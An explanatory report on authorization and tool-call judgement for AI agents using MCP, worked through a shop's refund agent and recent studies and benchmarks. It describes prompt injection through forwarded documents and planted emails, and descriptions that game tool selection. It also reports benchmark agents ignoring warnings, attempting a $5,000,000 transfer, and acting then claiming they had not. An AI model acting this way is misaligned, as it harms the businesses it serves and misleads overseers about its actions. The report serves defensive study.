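The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system staff use to log in to their work accounts. An administrator decides which groups may use which servers. When an employee logs in to a client such as Claude, the client gets a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee doesn't see a consent page for each server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, employees' access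 can change with their roles as they join, change departments or leave.

The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. At the extension's stable release, the Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and VS Code as clients, and seven companies with servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack later added support for using it with Claude. The IETF was still standardising the format of the signed statement when Ngiam described it on the blog of the vendor MintMCP.

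This clearly helps a security team that wants to cut off a former employee everywhere at once, but employees lose a moment when they might notice what they are allowing. A support worker at the shop may never see a notice that her AI assistant can issue refunds. The permissions are no finer than before, since they still depend on scopes, groups and roles.

### Agents that work without a person present

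Enterprise-Managed Authorization starts from an employee's login, so it doesn't cover the shop's own agent, which answers customers at night when nobody is logged in. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledged the wider gap in their August roadmap, writing that MCP authorization is "built around a person approving access in a browser", while callers are increasingly agents that run in the cloud, act for someone who isn't present or hand part of their work to subagents.

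The shop has two workarounds. It can keep using the manager's approval, in which case the client may receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The payment company's records would then attribute the agent's overnight refunds to the manager. Alternatively, the shop can let the agent log in as itself, the method in the payment company's OpenAPI document. The records would then identify the agent but not the person responsible for it. If this agent lacks a scope it needs during the night, there may be nobody to approve a new token, and the specification lets it abandon the call.

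Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees less need for anything new. He notes that company systems have long done background work after the user has left, and argues that established OAuth practice carries over to agents. He is right about how long access can last, but a refresh token only prolongs an earlier approval. It doesn't show which of several agents used it or give a subagent fewer permissions than the agent that started it.

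OAuth also addresses part of this problem through token exchange, defined in RFC 8693. A program can exchange one token for another with fewer scopes, and the new token can name both the person and the program acting for her. The shop's agent could use this to give a subagent a token that only reads orders. Tabata and Okai suggest token exchange for APIs that call other services, and both the gateway and the login software in their demonstration support it.

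The August roadmap planned to finish adding DPoP, an OAuth extension in which the client signs each request with a private key. A thief would then need that key as well as the token, whereas an ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. The roadmap also planned to define a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation using workload identity, in which the platform that runs a program confirms its identity. The agent would then need no long-lived password or API key that someone could steal.

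### How many servers require a token

These protections depend on the server requiring a token. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers on the public internet in four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026. The search used eleven sources, such as certificate logs, software registries and internet scanners, and confirmed 640 servers by starting an MCP exchange with each. Of the 414 servers that a testing program then examined more closely, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

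The paper later calls that figure the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. In the third round only, Padilla counted the servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, and found 106 among 464, or 22.8%.

Padilla's selection method also pushes both figures up. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the first exchange with a client that had no credentials. This excluded from the tests any server that demanded a token straight away, and those servers are the most likely to use OAuth. The population also changes quickly, and 193 of the 464 servers were gone three days later.

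Some of Padilla's findings are alarming whatever the true percentage. The confirmed servers offered 687 tools for running commands on their host machines without authentication. Padilla identified these tools by their names, such as `run_command`, and their descriptions, so some may do less than those suggest.

Zhou and colleagues had used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find a much larger set of servers, 40.55% of which required no authentication. Another 30.45% used OAuth, and the rest used fixed tokens or API keys. Their total probably counts some services more than once, since 387 of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined more closely were duplicates.

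Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, started from two public registries and reached a much lower figure. Of 179 listed servers, 76 were reachable, and only seven of these let a client read their tools without logging in. The paper dates the measurement to June 2025, but one of the registries, MCP's official one, opened that September, so at least some of the data must be later.

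| Study | Servers | Share open without a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.6% |
| Padilla, third round | 464 | 22.8% |
| Sohail | 76 | 9.2% |

Much of the spread comes from which servers were sampled. Of Sohail's 76 servers, 56 ran on Smithery, a hosting company that requires a login for every server it hosts, and none of these were open. Seven of the other 20 were open. A developer's choice of host may therefore affect whether a server is open more than any decision about security.

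An open server isn't necessarily a mistake, since a public weather service may not need to identify its callers. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by accident. Anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records from it, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Requiring OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic client registration, the feature that lets the attacker in the refund example sign up his own client. They tested only servers that offered this feature, so the results are weak evidence about OAuth servers without it, but they do support MCP's later decision to deprecate the feature.

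Sohail points out a drawback of restricting access to servers. Outside researchers can scan an open server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions, but 63 of the 76 servers required a login before showing any tools. If the payment company does the same, the shop must get a token before it can read the description of `issue_refund` and decide whether to trust it.

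## Why a permitted call can still be the wrong one

Suppose the shop's agent holds a token with the `refunds:write` scope, the shop's reviewer has approved the current definition of `issue_refund`, and the definition is accurate. The agent then sends this call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "8812", "amount": 180 }
}
```

The amount is below the shop's $200 limit for a single refund, so nothing in the call requires a supervisor. Whether the shop should pay depends on facts that are not in the definition, the call or the token.

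### One refund call in four situations

The agent could send this exact call, with the same token, in any of these situations:

| Situation | Right decision | Deciding fact | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a refund she is owed, and has had none in the past 30 days | Pay | No earlier refunds and no open dispute | The shop and the payment company |
| She has received $350 in the past 30 days | Ask a supervisor, because the total would reach $530 | The $350 | The shop |
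| Her bank has opened a card dispute over the order | Refuse | The open dispute | The bank, which notifies the payment company |
| The request appears in a document she forwarded, and she hasn't asked for a refund herself | Hold until she confirms | The source of the request | The host, which has the conversation |

The decision to pay requires as much checking as the others. An agent with no information about earlier refunds or disputes can't conclude that there were none.

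A party may also have only part of the information it needs. Suppose the shop paid $250 of the earlier $350 to the customer's card and gave her the other $100 as store credit. The payment company would add $180 to $250, get $430 and find no breach of a $500 limit. Only the shop has the records to calculate the full total of $530, which exceeds the limit.

A mistake caused by a forwarded document is harder to spot from outside. The customer might ask where her parcel is and attach an old email thread in which someone else wrote, "Please refund $180 for order 8812." If the model mistakes that sentence for her request, the payment company receives an ordinary refund call, and its records can't show that the instruction came from the attached thread.

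### The argument stated exactly

Let *d* be the declaration, *r* the request and *c* all the other facts that bear on the decision. A rule that uses only the declaration and the request is a function *f*(*d*, *r*). The right decision also depends on the other facts, so it is a function *g*(*d*, *r*, *c*). Now suppose that for two sets of facts, *c*₁ and *c*₂:

- *g*(*d*, *r*, *c*₁) = allow
- *g*(*d*, *r*, *c*₂) = refuse

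The rule has the same inputs both times, so it returns the same answer and is wrong at least once. The four refund situations call for four different decisions, so any such rule gets at most one right.

It makes no difference whether the rule is a line of code or a language model, as long as it has only those inputs. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because a rule that allows the call with probability *p* errs with probability 1 − *p* in the first situation and *p* in the second, which always add up to 1. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent's individual steps. A check on one step can't evaluate a property that the step doesn't determine, however accurate the check becomes.

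Adding the caller's identity and scopes, *i*, makes the rule *f*(*d*, *r*, *i*). This helps when *i* differs between situations. For example, the rule could reject a refund call from an agent with only `orders:read`. But in the table, the same agent uses the same token every time, so the rule still returns the same result in all four situations.

Rich Authorization Requests allow a separate token for each refund. These tokens would differ between the situations, but only because someone had checked the facts before issuing them, and the facts could change before the agent used the token. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a valid credential doesn't establish that an action is still authorized, because another agent may have used up the allowance or an earlier attempt may already have succeeded.

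Control theory has a more general version of the argument. In it, a supervisor is a program that observes events in a system and can block some of them. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call two histories "lookalike" if the supervisor observes the same events in both. If two acceptable histories look alike, and some next event is acceptable after one and possible after the other, the standard condition, observability, requires that event to be acceptable after both. A supervisor can enforce exactly the desired behaviour, without getting stuck, if and only if that behaviour is observable and controllable. Controllable roughly means that events the supervisor can't block never break the rules.

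A program that observes orders and refund requests but not card disputes fails this test. It cannot distinguish an order followed by a dispute from an order alone, yet a refund is acceptable only if there is no dispute. The shop can give the program a feed of disputes, or accept more restricted behaviour and block the refund in both cases.

Not every call needs this much care. If a tool returns tomorrow's weather from a public service, the right decision may be the same in almost every context. A rule that is sometimes wrong may still be worth using. Suppose one in every 100 of these refunds is a mistake that costs the shop the full $180. The average loss is $1.80 per refund, so spending $3 to check each one would lose money. That calculation fails if customers learn that nobody checks and start asking for refunds they aren't owed. It also works poorly for rare actions that could ruin the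 business, such as deleting its customer database.

A rule can also prevent wrong payments by sending every refund to a supervisor, but the supervisor then needs the missing facts. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw only a short description of the pending action approved 55% of the proposals that broke the user's rules. Reviewers who also had the exact arguments, the rules and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%.

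### The kinds of fact that a call leaves out

The facts that can change a decision fall into six overlapping kinds:

| Kind of fact | Question about the refund | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who asked for it, and why? | The user and the host |
| State of the records | Is the order in dispute or already refunded? | Whoever keeps the record |
| Running totals | How much has the customer received in 30 days? | Whoever has a record of every refund |
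| Separation of duties | Is the approver independent of the person who benefits? | The deployer |
| Timing | Has anything changed since the approval? | Whoever recorded the earlier event |
| Legal and contractual duties | Must the shop pay, or is it forbidden to? | The deployer and its advisers |

These facts are spread across the parties to a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides those parties into the user, the deployer, the main agent, its subagents and the tool's endpoint. A user may ask for something the deployer prohibits, and a deployer may connect tools that a user isn't entitled to use. The endpoint that carries out the call may have no record of either restriction.

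Whether a permitted call is right can depend on its purpose. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) note that deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when the message matters for work. They tested this by planting an email that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Forwarding was appropriate if the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. An unrestricted agent forwarded the messages even when it was only supposed to sort them.

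Their remedy, Conseca, has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request and other trusted information, and ordinary software enforces it. With Conseca, the agent forwarded the messages only when the user's task called for it. The researchers also compared how much work the agent completed under each policy:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
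|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, blocks every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The figures are averages over five runs of tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, so they illustrate the trade-off more than they measure it. Neither fixed policy distinguished between the two purposes. One allowed the forwarding in both cases, and the other blocked so much that the agent finished none of the tasks.

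Purpose also explains what the agent should do with the forwarded document. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from authority to make it. In their example, the user allows the agent to send a report to a partner, and a trusted directory can identify that partner as Alice. An instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob would widen that permission, which the document has no authority to do. Likewise, the customer's forwarded thread can be useful evidence, for instance that her lamp arrived broken, but it doesn't authorize a refund. Her own message wouldn't authorize one either, because it is a request, and the shop's rules determine whether the agent may grant it.

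*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) separates stateless policies, which use only the information in a request, from stateful ones, which also read records that change. A limit of $200 per refund is stateless, while a ban on refunding an order twice is stateful because enforcing it requires checking whether the shop has already refunded that order.

The record must also capture what the rule is about. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance company that sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. Software finds four exceptions in one application. One later step corrects a mismatched address, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third classes a difference in floor area as too small to matter. The final check counts one exception and lets the application through. Each step stayed within its remit, but together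 they decided a question that belonged to the senior person. The same could happen at the shop if one program relabelled some earlier refunds as "goodwill payments" and another left goodwill payments out of the customer's total.

**Running totals.** In another of the paper's examples, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A check on each purchase can't catch this unless it also has the day's total.

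*AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent identity, lets a token carry a budget, such as 50 cents. The budget sets a ceiling for that token but doesn't keep a running balance, and the protocol leaves enforcing limits on total spending to the software that runs the agent.

A correct total can go out of date before an agent acts on it if another agent is working at the same time. Suppose a customer has received $150 in the past 30 days and asks for two refunds of $180 on different orders, one by email and one by chat. Two copies of the agent look up the total at the same moment. Each adds $180, gets $330 and pays, so the customer has now received $510. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, because the first payment changed the total used to approve the second. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identified two main remaining gaps, enforcement at the moment of the call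 and limits on combined actions.

Many companies enforce separation of duties, so the same person can't both request a payment and approve it. Suppose a supervisor at the shop bought the lamp herself and then approves her own $180 refund. Her login is genuine and her role lets her approve refunds, but a check on her role alone would miss that she is also the customer. Her identity helps reveal the conflict only when it is checked against a record of who placed the order.

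An agent can make a permitted call that is still wrong if it accepts approval from a source that isn't entitled to give it. Zhou and Zhang consider a system that asks whether a confidential draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The strict format keeps out long hidden instructions, but it doesn't give whoever answers the authority to approve the release. If the shop's agent asked a subagent "Is this refund approved?" and got a "yes", it would still need to confirm that a person entitled to approve the refund had done so.

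**Timing.** *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists the time of a request among the contextual factors that access checks should consider. The shop's rules depend on how that time relates to other events, so reading a clock is not enough. The $180 refund that would bring the customer's total to $530 needs a supervisor today but might not need one next week, when some of the earlier $350 falls outside the 30-day period.

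An approval can expire in the same way. If a supervisor approves the refund at 10:00 and the bank opens a dispute at 10:20, the agent shouldn't pay at 10:30, even though the supervisor's decision was right on the facts she had. Peng and Wu also have the provider supply the time for such checks, because a caller could otherwise choose a time that lets its call through.

**Legal and contractual duties** can make it wrong to refuse a refund as well as to pay one. Consumer law in many countries gives online customers a period in which they can return goods for a refund. If the customer is within that period, the shop may owe her the $180. The supervisor can check the case, but the shop can't use its $500 rule to refuse her. The agent would need to find out which country's law applies, what she bought and when it arrived, none of which is in the call.

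The argument so far shows only that someone or something has to obtain such facts, not whether a language model can weigh them well.

### Publishing the conditions with the tool

A provider could publish a tool's conditions of use along with the tool. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way to do this for both MCP and A2A. Kadaboina argues that scopes establish whether a client may use an operation but not under what conditions, and that those conditions may change over time. His concern is partly legal, because under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, contracts an agent forms can bind the person it acts for, even if that person doesn't know about them.

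The proposal works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a numbered version of its usage policy. The policy is a list of claims, each of which permits, prohibits or requires something, sometimes under a stated constraint. Each tool lists the claims that apply to it.
2. Before its first call, the client fetches the policy and returns a record that covers every claim, noting whether it understood the claim and whether it disputes it.
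3. Before each call, the client compares its planned action with the relevant claims. It records its decision, the clause it used and its reasons.
4. When the provider publishes a new version, the client must review the policy again before it can continue.

The payment company might publish a claim like this one, simplified here:

```json
{
  "id": "claim-open-dispute",
  "rule_type": "prohibition",
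  "action": "refund",
  "asset": "order",
  "constraint": "dispute_open = true"
}
```

This would improve on the current tool definition because the agent would learn about the rule before making a call, and software could detect a changed rule by its new identifier.

Kadaboina's demonstration also seems at first to contradict the central argument, because a published rule produced two different decisions about the same operation. An agent called a data-analysis skill twice. The system blocked the first call, whose stated purpose was behavioural profiling, and allowed the second, whose stated purpose was statistical analysis.

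The agent supplied a different purpose each time, so the inputs weren't the same. The policy specified which fact mattered, but the agent had to supply it. An agent that wrote "statistical analysis" while building customer profiles would have passed. Kadaboina acknowledges that the proposal assumes good faith and that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it. The records show what the agent wrote about its decision, which may help in a later dispute, but they don't prove that it complied.

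The claim about disputes has a similar gap. The agent must check `dispute_open`, but the published policy can't contain its current value for order 8812. In the proposal's local mode, the agent would have to look up the dispute before making its own decision and sending the provider a record of it. In delegated mode, the agent must wait for the provider to evaluate and permit each planned call. The payment company could then check its current dispute records, but the decision would come from that check rather than from the published document.

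The payment company writes the policy, so the policy doesn't cover the shop's private rules, such as its $500 limit. The company could publish a separate policy for each customer, but it would have to keep up with every shop's rules and still wouldn't have a record of store credit. The shop also has a good reason to keep its limits private, since anyone who learned that refunds up to $200 need no supervisor could ask for $199.

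The proposal is still at version 0.1, written by one independent researcher who leaves most deliberate attacks for later work. For MCP, it places the policy in the server's reply to `initialize`, the opening message that MCP removed in July 2026. Moving the policy to the reply to `server/discover` should be a small change.

### Rules that the provider enforces itself

The payment company can enforce a rule without publishing it. When the call arrives, its server can look up order 8812 and refuse the refund if a dispute is open, even if the tool's definition doesn't mention disputes. This works well for facts the provider holds. The server can also prevent a refund larger than the order's remaining balance and add up all the refunds the company has made to one card.

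The company could also let each shop set limits in its account. If the shop entered its $500 limit and made every refund through this company, the payment server could hold the call that would bring the customer's total to $530. This is consistent with the central argument, because the server would use records that are in neither the declaration nor the request.

The payment company would still have no record of the $100 in store credit unless the shop sent it one. It also couldn't tell that a refund request came from a forwarded document, because the call doesn't include the conversation. The host could report the source, but the payment company would have to rely on that report.

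Rules can also get lost before they reach the provider. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this accurately but then gives the mail service a general permission to send email. The service can check that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, if the shop's systems reduce "refund up to $500 per customer in 30 days" to `refunds:write`, the payment company can't recover the limit from that permission.

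Peng and Wu raise a practical objection to putting every rule in the provider's code. A provider can write a database transaction that checks the total and pays the refund in one indivisible step, which solves the problem of two agents paying at once. But changing the rule may then mean changing trusted code, and outsiders can't easily tell which version of the rule allowed a payment. This matters more for the shop's limits, which it may want to change before a holiday sale, than for a stable rule such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

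The shop could instead run its own MCP server between the agent and the payment company. That server could combine the payment company's dispute records with the shop's refund totals and apply the shop's rules before passing on a call. The shop would then be both provider and deployer, so its server would have most of the facts. The host would still need to supply information about where the request came from.

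### What a filtered tool list does tell the agent

Discovery can provide some information about permission. If the agent's client can rely on the server to filter its tool list by credential, the presence of `issue_refund` is evidence that the agent is allowed to use it. Leaving a tool out of the list is useful too.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give some evidence that limiting agents to the tools for their role makes them safer. They work for Skilder, whose product assigns tools this way. In one of their tests, a user received ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it. Agents that could see every tool responded safely in 58.3% of 60 runs, while agents limited to the support role did so in all 60. The company designed the test and ran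 it on a simulated version of its product, but the result is plausible because the restricted agents had no way to reach the deletion tool.

The same product blocked refunds above $500. That kind of cap applies to the amount in the call, so the $180 refund would pass it in all four situations.

A list can also reflect what the user wants at the moment. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats scopes as an upper limit and narrows them for each request. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the export tool, even though the agent's credential covers it. Only the user's authenticated message can determine the list, so an attachment containing an instruction to export everything can't bring the export tool back. A host built this way could hide `issue_refund` when the customer had only asked about her parcel, so the forwarded document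 couldn't trigger a refund.

Zhu and Wang still check every call after filtering the list, because an agent can give the right tool the wrong inputs. In one of their examples, the user asks for an entry of $23.50 and the agent tries to create one for $2,350. Their system can also misread what the user wants. In their trials with language models, it accepted more authority than it should have at rates of 9.1% to 27.3%. All of these cases were drafts that it didn't execute, and no unsafe action ran to completion.

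The list's main limitation is that it can only show or hide a whole tool. The agent needs `issue_refund` both for the customer who has had no refunds and for the one who has received $350, because a supervisor can approve the second customer's refund. The list can also become outdated after the client fetches it, for example if a bank opens a dispute a minute later. A host could check the refunds, the dispute and the source of the request before each step and adjust the list, but it would then have the facts it needs to decide on the call itself.

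## How well models judge when to use a tool

The shop's owner might reply that this is what the language model is for. She can write her three refund rules into the agent's standing instructions, give it tools for looking up past refunds and open disputes, and leave the rest to the model, as she would with a new employee. The agent can then fetch facts that aren't in the declaration or the request before it decides. Whether this works depends on how reliably models fetch and apply the right facts, and on whether those facts are available.

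### How a model picks a tool

Once the tool list is in its context, the model either replies or calls a tool. It therefore decides whether to use a tool and which one to use in the same step. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes this step as a function that takes the request and the tools' metadata and returns either one of the tools or ⊥, meaning no tool.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, measured which parts of the metadata matter. Real tools with the same job vary a lot. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, the researchers found 169 records named `send_email`, which used 78 different sets of inputs between them. They then built groups of tools that could all do the same job but differed in one respect, such as the tool's name or its input schema, and offered them to five models. They modelled the probability that a model picks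 tool *i* as:

Pr(*i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the feature being varied (or, for descriptions, the more complete version) and 0 otherwise. The effect of that version is β, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position in the list. With two tools and position held fixed, having that version multiplies a tool's odds of selection by e^β.

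Input schemas had the largest effect. Among the estimates that differed clearly from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas, which changes the odds by a factor of about 46. For server names it was 1.48, a factor of about 4, and tool names rarely mattered. Renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number, while the requests gave email addresses. Renaming the field to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%.

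When tools differed only in name, their position in the list often determined which one a model picked. In a test with two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first one in at least 92% of trials.

Any of the tools would have done the job, so none of these choices was a mistake. When the request also required sending a copy of the email to a second person, which only one tool could do, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second in the list. This is good evidence that models match a request to a schema before they choose. The models were fairly modest and mostly ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

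The shop can count on that kind of matching only when the request shows which tool is right. Its agent has one `issue_refund` tool from the payment company and another from the gift-card company. If a customer writes "please put it back on my gift card", the model can easily choose between them. If she writes only "please refund order 8812" and both tools accept an order number, the model has to look up how she paid. If it doesn't, where her money goes may depend on the order in which the tools are listed.

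### What a change of wording can do

A provider can also attract calls with words that have nothing to do with a tool's function. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They ran every test in both orders because GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first of two identical tools. When the edited description claimed that the tool was the most effective function for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used that copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Adding "Developed by Google" led the same model to use the edited copy correctly in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5%, but made no difference to the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

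Both models are old, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about current ones. Li and colleagues found that their 2026 models tended to choose tools whose descriptions explained the inputs, which is a more sensible preference. But they didn't test boasts, so their results don't show that the weakness has gone.

Wording can also change whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the small open model Phi-4 called a tool in 45% of one set of tasks with one description and in 92% with another. Moving the description within the prompt also changed how often models called the tool. These results support Gaikwad's point that rewording a description can change what an agent does, at least for small models, though larger ones may vary less.

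### How many tools, and how similar

Anthropic warns in its documentation that models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded. It reports that in internal tests, letting the model search for tools as needed raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was more accurate without search than Opus 4 was with it, so improvements in the models have solved part of this problem.

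*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that going from only the relevant tools to 128 tools lowered scores for ordinary tool calling by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The test had just 31 entries per condition. The extra tools also came from unrelated domains, which may explain the small drop, because *ToolMATH* (2026) found that extra tools do more damage when they resemble the right one, especially in tasks with many steps. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), accuracy fell sharply as the number of available tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were also harder. Agents that had no MCP tools and worked only through the screen did worse on them too.

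So the shop could probably add a weather tool without much harm. Adding `issue_store_credit` and `reverse_charge` next to `issue_refund` would be riskier. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) builds its tests around similar tools like these. Some do almost the right thing, such as creating a calendar event when the task is to change one. Others are right but premature, such as updating an event before the agent knows which event the user means. Issuing a refund before the dispute check would also be premature.

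### Whether models hold back

Models generally seem inclined to call tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often call a tool for something they could answer directly, even when their internal states indicate that no tool is needed. A method that uses this internal signal cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%. Simpler methods changed the prompt or made the model reason first, and the best of them cut calls by 4.2% at similar accuracy. An unnecessary call in these tests wastes a fee and some time, but an unnecessary refund would cost the shop more, so it needs evidence from tasks where acting does harm.

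*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not act. It uses 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated services that agents reach through MCP. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change makes acting wrong. The change might be a missing detail in the request, two records that contradict each other or a checking tool that has stopped working. The agent passes the second task if it refuses or asks for clarification.

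An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignored the difference between the two tasks and acted with probability *p* would pass a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
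| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two top-scoring models have nearly the same score but would suit different uses. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that was more reliable at not using a tool when it shouldn't than at using one when it should. A test that only counted completed tasks would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash above it.

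The agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more careful when the task required changing something than when it required only a report. Three models tried to send a simulated bank transfer of $5,000,000, which failed only because the account held too little money.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the warning appeared along the way, the agent had received the warning in a tool's result and carried on. Better access to facts wouldn't have helped those agents. If the shop's agent behaved the same way, it could look up order 8812, receive `dispute_open: true` and still pay the refund.

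The scoring is strict in that an agent fails if it takes no harmful action but doesn't explain that it stopped. This happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back. In 19.7% of those runs it went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed that it hadn't, which is worse for the shop than an open mistake because nobody would look for it. Software generated all the tasks, although three people who each checked the same 100 pairs rated at least 94% of them well designed. The paper predates the models of late 2026. Up to then, newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at holding back.

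### Following a company's written rules

The tau-bench family of tests most closely resembles the shop's situation. A language model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent has working tools and a written company policy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives refund policies and change fees as examples of the rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct agent would have left. If the agent issues a refund that the policy forbids, the two don't match and the agent fails the task.

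*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in τ²-bench, the second version, require the agent to refuse, while others require it to change the records correctly. In the telecom part, the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk them through some of the steps.

Models have improved a lot on these tests. The best score in Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, which tested 2025 models on the original version, was 56%. By May 2026, the best scores on τ²-bench were 99.3% for telecom and 91.9% for retail, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail*. LLM Stats is a third-party collection of scores, and the three figures come from different tasks, so they don't form a single trend. Still, a model given a moderately long set of rules can now follow them most of the time.

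High scores on the older tests may overstate the models' ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that ends the conversation at once passes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that some tasks remain unsolvable even after revisions and that the usual way of combining the scores overrates some models.

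The older tests also give the agent its rules at the start, whereas a real company keeps many of its rules in manuals and help pages. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test called τ-Banking, set in an invented financial company with 698 documents. The agent has to find the rules that apply, and some of its tools appear only in the documents. The average task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

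In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's recent transactions, the company's rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that froze the card would make a valid call to the wrong tool.

The researchers report a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in each of *k* separate trials. These were the best results:

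| What the agent has | One trial | All four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Search over the documents | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| The documents it needs, already in its context | 39.7% | 26.8% |

The second row matters most for the owner's argument. These agents were given every relevant rule and had tools for the rest, but even the best one failed three in five tasks.

The fall from 39.7% to 26.8% is smaller than it would be if failures were random. If the agent had a 39.7% chance of passing each task and trials were independent, it would pass all four trials only 2.5% of the time (0.397⁴). The actual figure is about ten times that, so the agent must pass some tasks reliably and fail others repeatedly. A shop that found out which kinds of refund its agent always gets right could leave those to the agent and send the rest to a person.

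In about 4% of failures, the agent took the customer's word for something it could have checked. In one conversation, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents pay her. Another 5% or so of failures came from doing things in the wrong order, such as filing a dispute before requesting a higher credit limit, a request the bank rejects while a dispute is pending.

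Scores have since risen. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of a test from the same project, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These scores are about twice the best result in the original paper, though the set-ups may differ. Artificial Analysis compares the models' scores, costs and speed but not their success over four trials, so its ranking doesn't show whether the newer models are also more consistent.

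The model scored 51.3%, but it may not have broken the bank's rules in every task it failed, because an agent also fails if it gives up or recommends the second-best savings account. A breach may also leave no trace in the final state of the database. If the shop's agent skipped the dispute check and refunded an order that had no dispute, the records would look correct. Artificial Analysis also runs AutomationBench-AA, an office software test that partly addresses this problem by giving credit only for objectives that the agent completes without violating a guardrail.

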